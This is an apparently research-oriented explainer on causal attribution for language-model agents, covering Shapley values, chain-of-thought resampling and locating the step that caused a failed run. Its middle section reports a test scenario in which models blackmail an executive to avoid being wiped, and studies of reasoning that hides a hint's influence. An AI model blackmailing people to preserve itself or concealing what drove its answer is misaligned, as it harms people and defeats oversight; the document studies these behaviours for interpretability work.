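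Goethals and colleagues suggest searching sentences first, then the words within any sentence that matters. If the 20 words form four sentences of five words each and only one sentence matters, this search takes 1,000 outputs instead of 2,100. It can miss a cause spread over two sentences if masking either one alone does not change the agent's behaviour.

### Dividing the credit among tools

Removing parts one at a time can mislead when two parts do the same job. Suppose the shop's agent can find a purchase date in the order database or by searching emailed receipts. It gets the date right in 90% of runs with either tool or both, but in only 10% with neither. Removing either tool alone doesn't change the 90% rate, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that neither tool matters and remove both.

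The opposite error occurs when two parts work only together. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives the example of two features that are worth 1 together and 0 otherwise. Removing either one reduces the value from 1 to 0, so each gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to 2 instead of 1.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a game, solves both problems. It averages what a tool adds over every order in which someone could hand the tools to the agent. Write N for the set of all n tools, and v(S) for the result when the agent has only the tools in S. The share of tool i is

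$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what tool i adds to the tools in S, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those tools come before i. Two tools have only two possible orders. The database raises the success rate by 80 points if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes after the receipt search, so its Shapley value is the average, 40 points. The receipt search also gets 40 points, and the two values add up to the full rise from 10% to 90%. In the example from Naudot and colleagues, each feature gets one half.

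Shapley values add up to the total effect if v(S) is a fixed number. For a stochastic agent, v(S) varies from run to run, and Naudot and colleagues work out the consequences. Each subset appears several times in the calculation, sometimes with a plus sign and sometimes with a minus. If the software reruns the agent each time a subset appears, the results may not cancel, and the values may no longer add up to the total effect. If it runs the agent once per subset and stores the result, the values add up exactly, and eight tools take 256 runs instead of 2,048. But a single stored run makes the agent look less random than it is. The shop could instead store the average of ten runs per subset, which keeps the sum exact and reduces the noise but takes 2,560 runs.

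*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) estimates the Shapley value of each tool without testing every subset of tools. The agent answers a request with all its tools, then without each tool in turn, then with a random sample of the other subsets. A subset's value is the similarity in meaning between its answer and the answer given with all the tools. For eight tools, sampling half of the other subsets takes about 130 evaluations instead of 256. At that sampling rate, the number still doubles with each additional tool and exceeds 500,000 for 20 tools.

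Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini on questions about arithmetic, share prices and general knowledge. When the agent was asked to calculate (5+6)*3, its calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98 in three repetitions, always the highest of three tools. Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the new answer's similarity to the original by 0.67 on average, while removing the lowest-scoring one reduced it by 0.05. When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as a music player and a hotel booker, the right tool averaged 0.53 and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The right tool scored highest for six of seven prompts.

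These results are less impressive than they look. The removal test is partly circular, because each tool's score already includes the effect of removing it. Each question also had one obviously suitable tool, which a log of the agent's tool calls might well have identified too.

A more serious problem for stochastic agents is that AgentSHAP runs each subset only once. Horovicz repeated the whole procedure three times to check its consistency, but each repetition still compared single answers with a single first answer. This hardly matters for arithmetic, where the answers barely vary. For the headphone ticket, the first run has a 40% chance of paying the refund. If it does, every run that refuses is counted as different from the first answer, whatever tools the agent had. A second analysis that started from a refusal could rank the tools differently. The shop would do better to run each subset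 ten times and use the share of runs that pay as v(S), which would take about 1,300 runs with the same sample of subsets.

### Input the agent would not normally meet

Agents work with many different sets of tools, so removing one tool leaves an agent in a fairly ordinary situation, but replacing a word with underscores creates a less ordinary sentence. LLaMA continued one of the toxicity prompts, "This is the Tinker Bell school of foreign policy that", with something toxic 6 times in 100. Masking any one of "is", "the", "Bell", "of" or "foreign" reduced the count to 0. The word "of" seems unlikely to make a sentence toxic, so the underscores themselves may have changed how the model continued the text, perhaps by making it look like a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Adding underscores without removing any words would be a simple way to check. Goethals and colleagues got comparable results with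 the models' own masking tokens, but those also leave a gap in the sentence, so the results don't show whether the gap itself has an effect.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that explanations based on masking words can mislead people when the masked input is unlike the model's training data. They accept that masking causes the change in the model's output. But people who read that a word was "important" expect to find out how the model has learned to use that word, and on unfamiliar input the output depends heavily on accidents, such as the random numbers that set the model's initial state. In their example, a model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask, which never appeared in training, so the explanation compares the model's output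 for the real word with an arbitrary output.

Their remedy is to also train the model on a copy of each example with most of its words removed. This reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The shop cannot do this with a commercial model it rents, but it can replace the suspicious sentence with a natural one. "Your colleague on the phone was very friendly" mentions the same call without the promise. If the agent then pays in 10 runs out of 100 instead of 40, the promise made the difference, and if it still pays in 40, something else did. *Would this change your answer?* relies on natural edits like this. Renaming two parameters in a piece of code, for example, reduced a model's wrong answers from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30. A full investigation costs roughly $1 to $2.

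Natural edits, such as paraphrases, also need a control. Goethals and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the sentences that their search had linked to negative stories, and the average negativity fell from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Some of the random sentences were also among those the search had identified, but much of the fall may have come from the paraphrasing itself, since chat models tend to rephrase things positively.

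Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, automate natural replacement on a larger scale. The model under study first names concepts that help to separate the possible answers, such as fever or sensitivity to light when distinguishing migraine from sinusitis and influenza. It then rewrites a patient's description so that one concept points more, or less, towards one of the diseases. The software accepts the rewrite if that concept changed as intended and at most one or two others changed. Otherwise the model tries again, up to five times. Each accepted text is the starting point for the next rewrite, which produces a chain of counterfactuals. An algorithm then uses all the chains to infer a causal graph, a diagram with arrows between concepts and from concepts to the model's answer.

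To check the graphs, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues predicted each model's answers using only the concepts with arrows leading directly to the answer. These predictions were consistently but modestly more accurate than the average for other sets of concepts, by 2 to 8 percentage points across three models and three tasks.

A rewrite can sound natural and still change more than it should. In one example, "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" becomes "I feel a strong headache since this morning". This removes the sensitivity to light but also adds a time of onset. The acceptance check covers only concepts already on the list, so it can miss other changes. The model that writes the rewrites also checks them, so its mistakes can go unnoticed.

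The models gave their answers at temperature 0, so the graphs don't describe how often a sampling agent would choose each answer. Building the chains with Gemini 2 Flash cost about $540 in API fees, while the two open models took less than $5 of computing time on the institution's own cluster. That may be reasonable for mapping how a model handles a whole task, but for a single refund ticket, a few handwritten replacements with 100 runs each would be more useful.

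## Which sentences in the agent's written reasoning change what it does?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. This text becomes part of the context, so everything the agent does afterwards can depend on it. In run 17, the shop's agent might have written, "The customer says a colleague approved this. We should honour what staff promise. I'll issue the refund." This chain is only one of many the agent could have written about the same ticket. The agent might have issued the refund without the second sentence, even though an auditor could easily take that sentence for the reason.

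She can find out by resampling, which means letting the unchanged agent rewrite the rest from a chosen point. Suppose she keeps everything before "We should honour what staff promise" and generates 100 continuations, of which 45 end in a refund. When she also keeps that sentence, 90 of 100 do. Writing the sentence raised the probability of a refund by 45 percentage points. The same procedure works for tool calls, except that tool calls also change the world outside the text.

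### Regenerating from one sentence

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) applied this procedure to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The data were one correct and one incorrect chain for each of ten hard maths problems, which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

To measure a sentence S, they kept the text before it and generated 100 continuations, each beginning with a new sentence T in its place. They generated another 100 continuations with S left in. Many of the new sentences only reworded S, which says little about what would happen without it, so they dropped those. An embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, provided the test. If the similarity between the two lists was below 0.8, the sentences counted as different. They then compared the final answers:

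$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Here A′ is the answer after a sentence with a different meaning, and A is the answer after the original. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The KL divergence between the agent's action distributions without and with a sentence is 0 if the distributions match and grows as they become more different. If the agent gives a refund 10% of the time without the sentence and 40% of the time with it, the divergence is 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.23 with natural logarithms.

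The threshold of 0.8 was the median similarity between original and replacement sentences in the data, so half the replacements counted as different regardless of how many made a different point. The share counted as different varied by type of sentence. Replacements for calculations were usually similar to the originals, which left few continuations to compare. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become noisy with fewer than about ten.

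### Plans and second thoughts

Earlier studies often interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once. When Bogdan and colleagues did this, calculations changed the answer most. When they let the model finish its reasoning instead, the most important sentences were plans and expressions of uncertainty, including those where the model backtracked. Calculations, which made up about a third of all sentences, mattered less. A smaller model from a different family showed the same pattern.

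One problem, finding the number of binary digits in the base-16 number 66666, shows why the two methods disagree. The model first assumed that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model planned to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of eventually answering correctly rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point gave 0% accuracy because the model hadn't done the conversion yet, so this method can't measure the value of a plan before the model carries it out.

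The forced-answer approach suits the narrower question of whether the model uses the content of a step it has already written. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in a step, forced an answer, and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. By this test, over 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote on one set of maths problems had almost no influence.

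Bogdan and colleagues also measured the influence of one sentence on another. The formula compares how often a later sentence, or one very similar to it, appears with and without the earlier one:

$$\text{importance}(S_i \to S_f) = P(S_f \text{ appears} \mid S_i) - P(S_f \text{ appears} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$$

In one of the incorrect chains, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. Its plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Later it computed a difference of 89, which raised by 0.24 the probability of its remarking that this seemed quite large. That remark made several rounds of checking more likely. The correct difference is 90, but the model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49. One of the late checks recounted the hundreds place, where the count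 was already correct. This did not fix the error, but it still raised the probability of the final answer by 0.41.

### Did the sentence help or harm?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object that KL divergence gives the size of a change but doesn't show whether a step moved the model towards its final answer or away from it, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. KL divergence is also never negative, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. Two batches of 100 continuations from the same point will have a KL divergence of about 0.01 on average if the outcome is yes or no and neither is rare.

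They use a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

V is the probability of reaching the final answer from the text so far, s, and Q is that probability after the model adds step a. For the sentence about honouring promises, V is 0.45 and Q is 0.90, so the advantage, Q − V, is +0.45.

Few steps had a large effect on the final answer. Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations per step and looked for steps that almost certainly changed the answer's probability by more than 10 percentage points. In chains from a small Qwen model with its long "thinking mode" turned off, only 1.8% of steps did so, and the share was even lower with the mode on. Such steps can be hard to recognise by reading. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first remark, about the problem setup in general, had no effect, but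 the later one, about the coordinates of point A, raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Expressions of uncertainty were again among the most influential steps in correct solutions. In thinking mode, calculations were too, although they had ranked low in *Thought Anchors*. The studies used different models and divided the text differently, so the low rank of calculations may not hold generally.

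The measures also suit different purposes. The advantage doesn't filter out rewordings, so a step the model would almost always write has an advantage near 0, even if the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues give the example of a model working through a logical expression it always gets right. Each intermediate result is necessary, but none makes the right answer more likely. The advantage is therefore the right measure for an auditor who wants to know where run 17 went wrong by chance, while an engineer who wants to know what the agent would do if it never had a certain thought needs a measure that removes the thought.

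### Ideas that come back

Removing a thought is harder than replacing a sentence. If the shop's agent doesn't write "We should honour what staff promise" at one point, it may write much the same thing three sentences later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) similarly reports that interventions on a single step had little effect because the model could recover the answer from other steps.

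*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measures this persistence with a score called resilience. The software regenerates the chain from the target sentence and searches the new text for the closest match. If the match is similar enough, the software regenerates from that match and searches again. The resilience score is the number of times the idea reappears before a regeneration no longer contains it, up to a set limit.

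They then define a stricter kind of importance, using only continuations in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\ \|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

The only change from the earlier formula is that every later sentence T, not just the first, must differ in meaning from the original.

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a well-known test scenario. A model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe Alex at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning often includes lines such as "My primary goal is survival." The researchers tested whether such lines lead to the blackmail.

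For each of four open models, the researchers took 20 chains that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared most easily, after about one to four rounds of resampling. When they did not reappear, the outcomes changed by only about 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, that corresponds to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points, which is less than the difference expected by chance between two batches of 100 continuations. Sentences that formed a plan had clearly larger effects. With the simpler measure, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

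The evidence that sentences about self-preservation have little effect is fairly convincing. Adding them to the chain also had almost no effect, and the labelling instructions put plans that emphasised survival in the self-preservation category, which should have raised its score. But this doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, because the emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt and a model can respond to them without writing about survival. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and not definitive evidence. Removing the planned wipe from the emails would test the motive more directly.

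The high score for plans is more suspect, because a continuation that ends in blackmail will usually contain a plan to blackmail someone. Keeping only the continuations without such a plan therefore removes most of those that end in blackmail, even if the original sentence had no influence. The same problem would affect "I'll issue the refund" in the shop's chain.

### Handwritten and natural changes

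Researchers can also add a thought to the reasoning and see whether it changes the outcome. One way is to write a sentence themselves, such as "But wait, is this really the right approach?", and insert it. Macar and colleagues call this an off-policy change if the model would be unlikely to write that sentence at that point. For an on-policy change, they sample many possible next sentences from the model and choose one that expresses the desired meaning.

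They compared the two in the blackmail scenario and a related whistleblowing scenario, using sentences that, for example, expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other models or from the same model's other chains had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences the model generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether.

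Part of the difference may come from how specific the sentences were. In one chain, the model considered whether Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the generated sentence was "However, that's speculative." That sentence refers to the idea just before it, while a stock phrase like "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. A fairer test would include handwritten sentences that address the same point as the generated ones.

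Handwritten and generated sentences also differed less in their immediate effects than in their effects on final outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of generated ones changed the model's plan in the text that followed. On maths problems, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often (64.7%, compared with 55.1% for generated ones), and the model ignored generated sentences more often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. The advantage of generated sentences therefore seems to vary with the task.

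Other experiments help explain why foreign text often has little effect. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted false facts, wrong steps and Wikipedia passages into the reasoning of nine open models. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after expressing doubt, although irrelevant or misleading text could more than triple the length of their reasoning. All nine models had already solved these problems, so recovery was easier than it would be on borderline cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that some frontier models identify inserted text as foreign, while others return to their usual answer without mentioning it. When an insertion has no effect, the model may therefore have rejected the sentence, and a similar thought of its own might still have made a difference.

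### Moving the reasoning to another prompt

A chain can also leave out what influenced it. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 points more likely, and for each they found a chain that reached it without mentioning the hint.

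They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first sentence of the chain, and generated 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. If the hint acted through the reasoning, the hinted answer would become more common as they kept more sentences, whereas keeping them would have no effect if the hint acted only through the prompt.

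It did become more common, usually gradually rather than in a jump at any one sentence. The hint also made the model use the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, 30% less often. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged" reasoning. The text does lead to the answer, but the hint has influenced which facts the model recalls and whether it reconsiders, so there may be no single false statement for a reader to find.

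An independent rerun, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, gave the same chains of thought (CoT) to two smaller models. It also transplanted correct reasoning as a useful control.

| Model receiving the text | Hinted answer, before and after misled reasoning | Correct answer, before and after correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters | 30% → 93% | 33% → 91% |
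| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 30% → 77% | 36% → 84% |

The models followed misled and correct reasoning to about the same extent. When the Qwen model did not follow the reasoning, whether misled or correct, it was mostly because the text contradicted the answer it already tended to give. The transplant therefore shows that the reasoning carries the hint's influence, but not that misled reasoning is especially persuasive. The high figures at the end are unsurprising because the transplanted text usually includes its conclusion by then. The rerun also showed that the 47 problems listed in the original data contained only 38 different questions.

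The shop could use the same method to find out how the customer's claim about a colleague leads to refunds. It would take reasoning from runs with the claim, attach it to the ticket without the claim, and count the refunds. If the refund rate stayed close to 10%, the claim would have to influence the agent mainly through the ticket itself, not the written reasoning, so editing the reasoning would prevent few refunds.

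### One chain in depth, or 500 chains once

Generating 100 continuations from each sentence of a 144-sentence chain takes 14,400 in total, and the result describes only that chain. The same number could cover 500 chains of about 29 sentences, with one continuation from each sentence. A single continuation provides almost no information about its sentence's effect, but averaging over many similar sentences can show the usual effect of a type of thought.

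Macar and colleagues used the second approach to study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant for a mid-level IT position. They chose eight résumés on which its answers varied, and gave each one four different names, stereotypically Black or white and male or female. For every combination they generated 500 chains, then one continuation from each sentence. They grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning, after replacing names and pronouns with neutral words. The effect of a cluster C is the average change in the probability of a yes:

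$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\big[\,p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})\,\big]$$

Reminders that the question was only whether to interview the person had some of the largest positive effects, raising the probability of a yes by up to 7.5 points. For one résumé, the remark that the applicant was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered that probability by 5.9 points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already made the decision clear. Counting which sentences go with which decisions would have greatly overstated its effect.

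The model also tended to write different sentences for different applicants. Sentences that were more common for Black women than for white men tended to have more positive effects, though the correlation was a modest 0.25. In a separate regression without resampling, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between these two groups. The model almost never mentioned race or gender as a reason.

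Averages can hide differences between cases. Macar and colleagues report that describing an applicant as overqualified was one of the most common ways to encourage a no. But in their results, "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the most positive sentences for four of the eight résumés, with effects of 1.0 to 1.3 points. These figures may also be partly noise. If each continuation were as uncertain as a coin toss, a cluster would need about 5,000 sentences for a standard error of 1 point.

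The deep approach suits the shop auditor's question about run 17, and the broad one suits the engineer's question about what usually leads to a refund. Both need a model that can continue from a partly written chain of reasoning. The studies here that regenerate reasoning used open models.

### When the answer barely varies

Resampling can detect an effect only if the outcome can still vary. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model sometimes failed, and left out the part of each chain after which the model gave the same answer more than 98% of the time. Macar and colleagues chose résumés with mixed decisions. The findings therefore apply to borderline cases, and the same kinds of sentences may matter less when the agent would almost always make the same decision.

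Du and colleagues saw this when they asked a small model to judge everyday moral conflicts. When the prompt didn't suggest an answer, 58% of the model's reasoning chains contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final judgement. When the prompt did suggest one, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and only 15% of the chains contained such a step. Even sentences that mentioned the suggestion usually had no measurable effect, because the suggestion had settled the answer before the model wrote them. If the shop's agent paid on 99 of every 100 tickets like this one, regenerating its reasoning would show very little, and the shop would learn more by changing the ticket.

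## Which action in a failed run caused the failure?

Run 52 is another of the 40 runs in which the shop's agent paid the undue refund. The agent looked up the order and saw that it was 47 days old. It then asked the customer whether a colleague had really approved the refund, and she said yes. The agent issued the refund and wrote a polite confirmation.

Before the third step, the agent had already decided to give the refund on the customer's word. An engineer might start with the third step because the agent issued the refund there, but a warning attached to the refund tool would probably come too late. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Jaineet Shah calls blaming the refund call in a case like this a category error, since the call only carries out a decision from an earlier step. Logs don't mark that earlier step, and language models that only read the log usually identify the wrong one.

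### Choosing again at one step

Shah treats a run as a causal model in which every action, every observation and the final outcome depend on what came before them. A tester can change one part and let the agent redo everything after it. The software offers five interventions, which the shop could apply to the second step of run 52.

| Intervention | Example at step 2 of run 52 |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action from the same policy | The agent chooses again whether to ask, refuse or escalate |
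| Force a particular action | The agent passes the case to a human employee |
| Replace the observation | The customer answers no |
| Edit the history | The ticket no longer mentions a colleague |
| Change the policy | A different model takes over |

Editing the history changes only what the agent reads. If the agent has already sent a payment, deleting it from the conversation does not bring the money back. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) therefore distinguishes the effect of what the agent reads from the total effect of a mistake. Measuring the total effect requires restarting the run from before the mistake, or changing the history and the outside world together.

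The search for a cause relies on the redraw, which applies resampling to a whole step and needs no idea of what the right action would have been. The software makes K continuations, each starting with a new choice at step k. Since the original run ended in a refund, the effect of step k is

$$\text{effect}_k = 1 - P(\text{refund} \mid \text{redraw from step } k)$$

With a simulated customer and K = 100, the shop might get these fictional results:

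| Redraw from | Continuations that end in a refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: look up the order | 40 | 60 points |
| Step 2: ask the customer about the colleague | 38 | 62 points |
| Step 3: issue the refund | 98 | 2 points |
| Step 4: write the confirmation | 100 | 0 points |

Looking up the order was harmless, but its measured effect is almost as large as that of the question to the customer, only because a continuation from step 1 also redraws step 2. Continuing from any early step in any run also redraws the steps after it, so the size of the effect cannot show which step caused the failure. Reusing the original random draws in the later steps would help to isolate the effect of step 1, but Shah considers this hard once the two runs contain different text.

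*Causal Agent Replay* addresses this with a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, meaning the last point at which choosing again could have rescued the run. The interval comes from a bootstrap, in which the software repeatedly draws 100 results at random, with repeats allowed, from the original 100 to measure how much the effect varies. For step 3, about 13% of these redrawn sets would contain no rescue, so the interval includes zero and the rule correctly selects step 2.

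This answer depends on the number of continuations. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 from each step, and 20 of those from step 3 avoid the refund. The rate is still 2%, but the interval now excludes zero, so the rule selects the refund call, which is a worse answer even though it is based on more data.

### Runs without a turning point

The rule works less well when the chance of rescue falls gradually. Suppose a run has ten steps, and the chance of rescue starts at 50% and drops by 5 points at each step until it reaches zero. All ten steps contributed equally to the failure, but which one the rule names depends on how many continuations the software runs. With a standard bootstrap, the confidence interval for an effect excludes zero once about four continuations have succeeded, regardless of the total. With 20 continuations per step, the rule would typically name step 7, before which the chance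 is still 20%. With 100, it would typically name step 10.

Real runs often look like this. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed attempts to repair software. They write V(h) for the probability of success from a given history, and measure the loss at each step t as

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

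In run 52, where success means no refund, the chance of success falls from 62% to 2% at step 2, a loss of 60 points. Running more continuations would only make this figure more precise. The losses in a failed run add up to the agent's original chance of success, so each step's loss also measures its share of the blame.

Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if a single step accounts for at least half of the loss, and erosion otherwise. They found 17 cliffs and 30 erosions. They also looked for a point of no return, the earliest step after which they could be confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%. It came a median of six steps after the largest loss, so looking for the last point at which a run could be rescued can identify a step well after the one that did the most damage. Their fixed threshold avoids one fault of the point-of-commitment rule, whose answer keeps moving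 later as continuations are added.

The largest losses tended to come early. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest loss came at or before the agent's first code edit. In one repair to the plotting library Matplotlib, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program. Nine of 32 continuations from before the search succeeded, and none from after it did. The visible damage came later, as it did in the refund example.

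Even this method often doesn't identify the exact step. It took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, some of which served only to test other models' answers. In simulated repetitions without those extra tests, the procedure found the step with the largest loss only 28% of the time, and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. Some of the measured loss also came from the 100-step limit rather than from bad actions. Each continuation got only the steps left in the original run, so later restarts had less time to succeed. When the researchers gave continuations of ten runs the full 100 steps, the location of the largest loss moved by more than three steps in four of those runs.

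*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) goes further and describes agent failure in general as a "gradual compound process", in which each unusual tool call makes the next one more likely. It rejects the idea of a single pivotal mistake, which is hard to reconcile with the 17 cliffs. *Before the Fall*, a study of agents that handle calendars, orders, files and stock, found a mixture that seems more realistic. It compares the probability of failure from each point with the probability from the start. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a point after which failure became distinctly more likely. There is no good basis for naming a step in the other 12, because 5 were likely to fail from the outset and 7 gave results too unstable to classify.

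### When two mistakes share the blame

Some failures happen only when the agent makes two mistakes. Suppose the agent issues an undue refund only if it misreads the purchase date and later skips a check that would have caught the error. Each mistake happens 30% of the time, independently of the other, and the failed run contains both. If the agent redraws both steps, it issues the refund 9% of the time, so the two mistakes together account for 91 percentage points of the failure probability.

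If an investigator redraws one step and keeps the mistake at the other, the refund rate falls from 100% to 30%. Each step then has an effect of 70 points, and the two effects add up to 140. If the investigator instead redraws both steps, the refund rate is 9%, and putting one mistake back raises it to 30%. Each step then has an effect of 21 points, for a total of 42. The two methods differ more when mistakes are rarer. If each mistake happens 1% of the time, each step has an effect of 99 points by the first method and about 1 point by the second.

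Shapley values, which earlier divided the credit among an agent's tools, can divide the blame among its steps. Now v(S) is the probability of failure when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws all the others. With two steps, the Shapley value of each is the average of the two effects above:

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.21 + 0.70) = 0.455$$

Together they add up to 0.91, the true total. *Causal Agent Replay* includes a test with the same total and a third step that has no influence. The software estimated the three steps' values as 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, which summed to 0.909.

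To get these estimates, the software adds the steps back in random orders and pairs each order with its reverse to reduce noise. It reruns the agent each time a set of steps comes up, even if it has already tested that set, because reusing stored results would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

Shapley values can also repeat the error described at the start of this section. In run 52, we can keep the order lookup in place and divide the blame between the question to the customer and the refund call. With neither held, the agent issues the refund 38% of the time. Holding only the question raises this to 98%, and holding the refund call raises it to 100%, because the agent then pays whatever else it does. The question therefore gets 30 points and the refund call gets 32. The arithmetic is correct, but an engineer looking for the step where the agent made its decision would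 wrongly pick the refund call. Holding a late action after redrawing an early one can also produce runs that make no sense, such as one where the agent refuses a refund and then issues it.

Some evidence suggests that mistakes in real runs combine. *VERSE* (2026), which presents a method for improving the software around agents, inserted faults into runs. Single faults caused 35.7% of runs to fail. Pairs of faults caused 81.0% to fail, more than either fault in a pair did alone. This doesn't show that the faults needed each other to cause a failure, since two unrelated faults would also cause more failures than one.

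Shah validated both estimators only on two synthetic models, which are small artificial processes with a known cause. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the point-of-commitment rule identified that step. The other was the two-mistake test. A demonstration with a customer-support agent also gave a sensible answer, but no one knows the true effects in that run. The tests therefore confirm that the estimators work when a clear cause exists, but most of the 47 coding failures had no clear cause.

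### Correcting an action

Resampling an action reveals little when the agent makes the same mistake every time, just as regenerating its reasoning reveals little when the answer barely varies. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) deliberately studies failures of this kind and tests them by replacing the agent's action with a better one.

The benchmark simulates the back office of an online retailer, where agents built on small models do tasks such as working out compensation for late deliveries or handling product recalls. Another model, the diagnoser, reads a failed run and picks one step and an action to replace it. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement, and has the original agent continue from there five times. The diagnoser can't use the replacement to give the agent extra guidance, because the software discards or shortens any free text in it.

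The agent might also have succeeded on a second try without help. The software therefore makes five placebo runs, which start from the same point with the agent's original action left in place. With Y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score for replacing action a at step t with a′ is

$$\hat\rho(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

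If four corrected runs and one placebo run succeed, the score is 60 percentage points.

To remove failures that were mostly bad luck, Canale and Soulis first kept only those where the agent also failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, which left 78. They then replayed the agent's own action at the first irreversible step, such as a refund or an email, and dropped the failure if more than one of five continuations succeeded. The remaining 62 failures averaged 66 steps, and the agent recovered by itself in 3.5% of their continuations.

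The placebo was still necessary, because 27.7% of continuations succeeded when the researchers restarted the same failures from random steps with the original action. It also changed the comparison between diagnosers. Corrections by Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro led to success in 53.5% and 53.2% of runs, but after subtracting the placebo runs, their scores were 48.4 and 42.3 points, because more of DeepSeek's successes would have happened without the correction.

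The 13 diagnosers scored between +32.3 and +51.3 points. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. No two models differed significantly after correction for the 78 pairwise comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. Individual diagnoses were less stable than the averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step in 74% of them.

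For five of the failures, no model produced a continuation that repaired the run. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single action can't undo. In such a run, correcting a real mistake may have no effect on the outcome, so a failed repair doesn't show that the original step was correct. There may also have been a good correction that none of the 13 models found.

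### Repairs that don't find the cause

A successful repair shows that a different action at that point can save the run, but not that the failure began there. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. A diagnoser can make the agent read the policy at step 5 or pay the right amount at step 40. Both repairs deserve full marks under their rule, though only the one at step 5 explains why the agent got the amount wrong.

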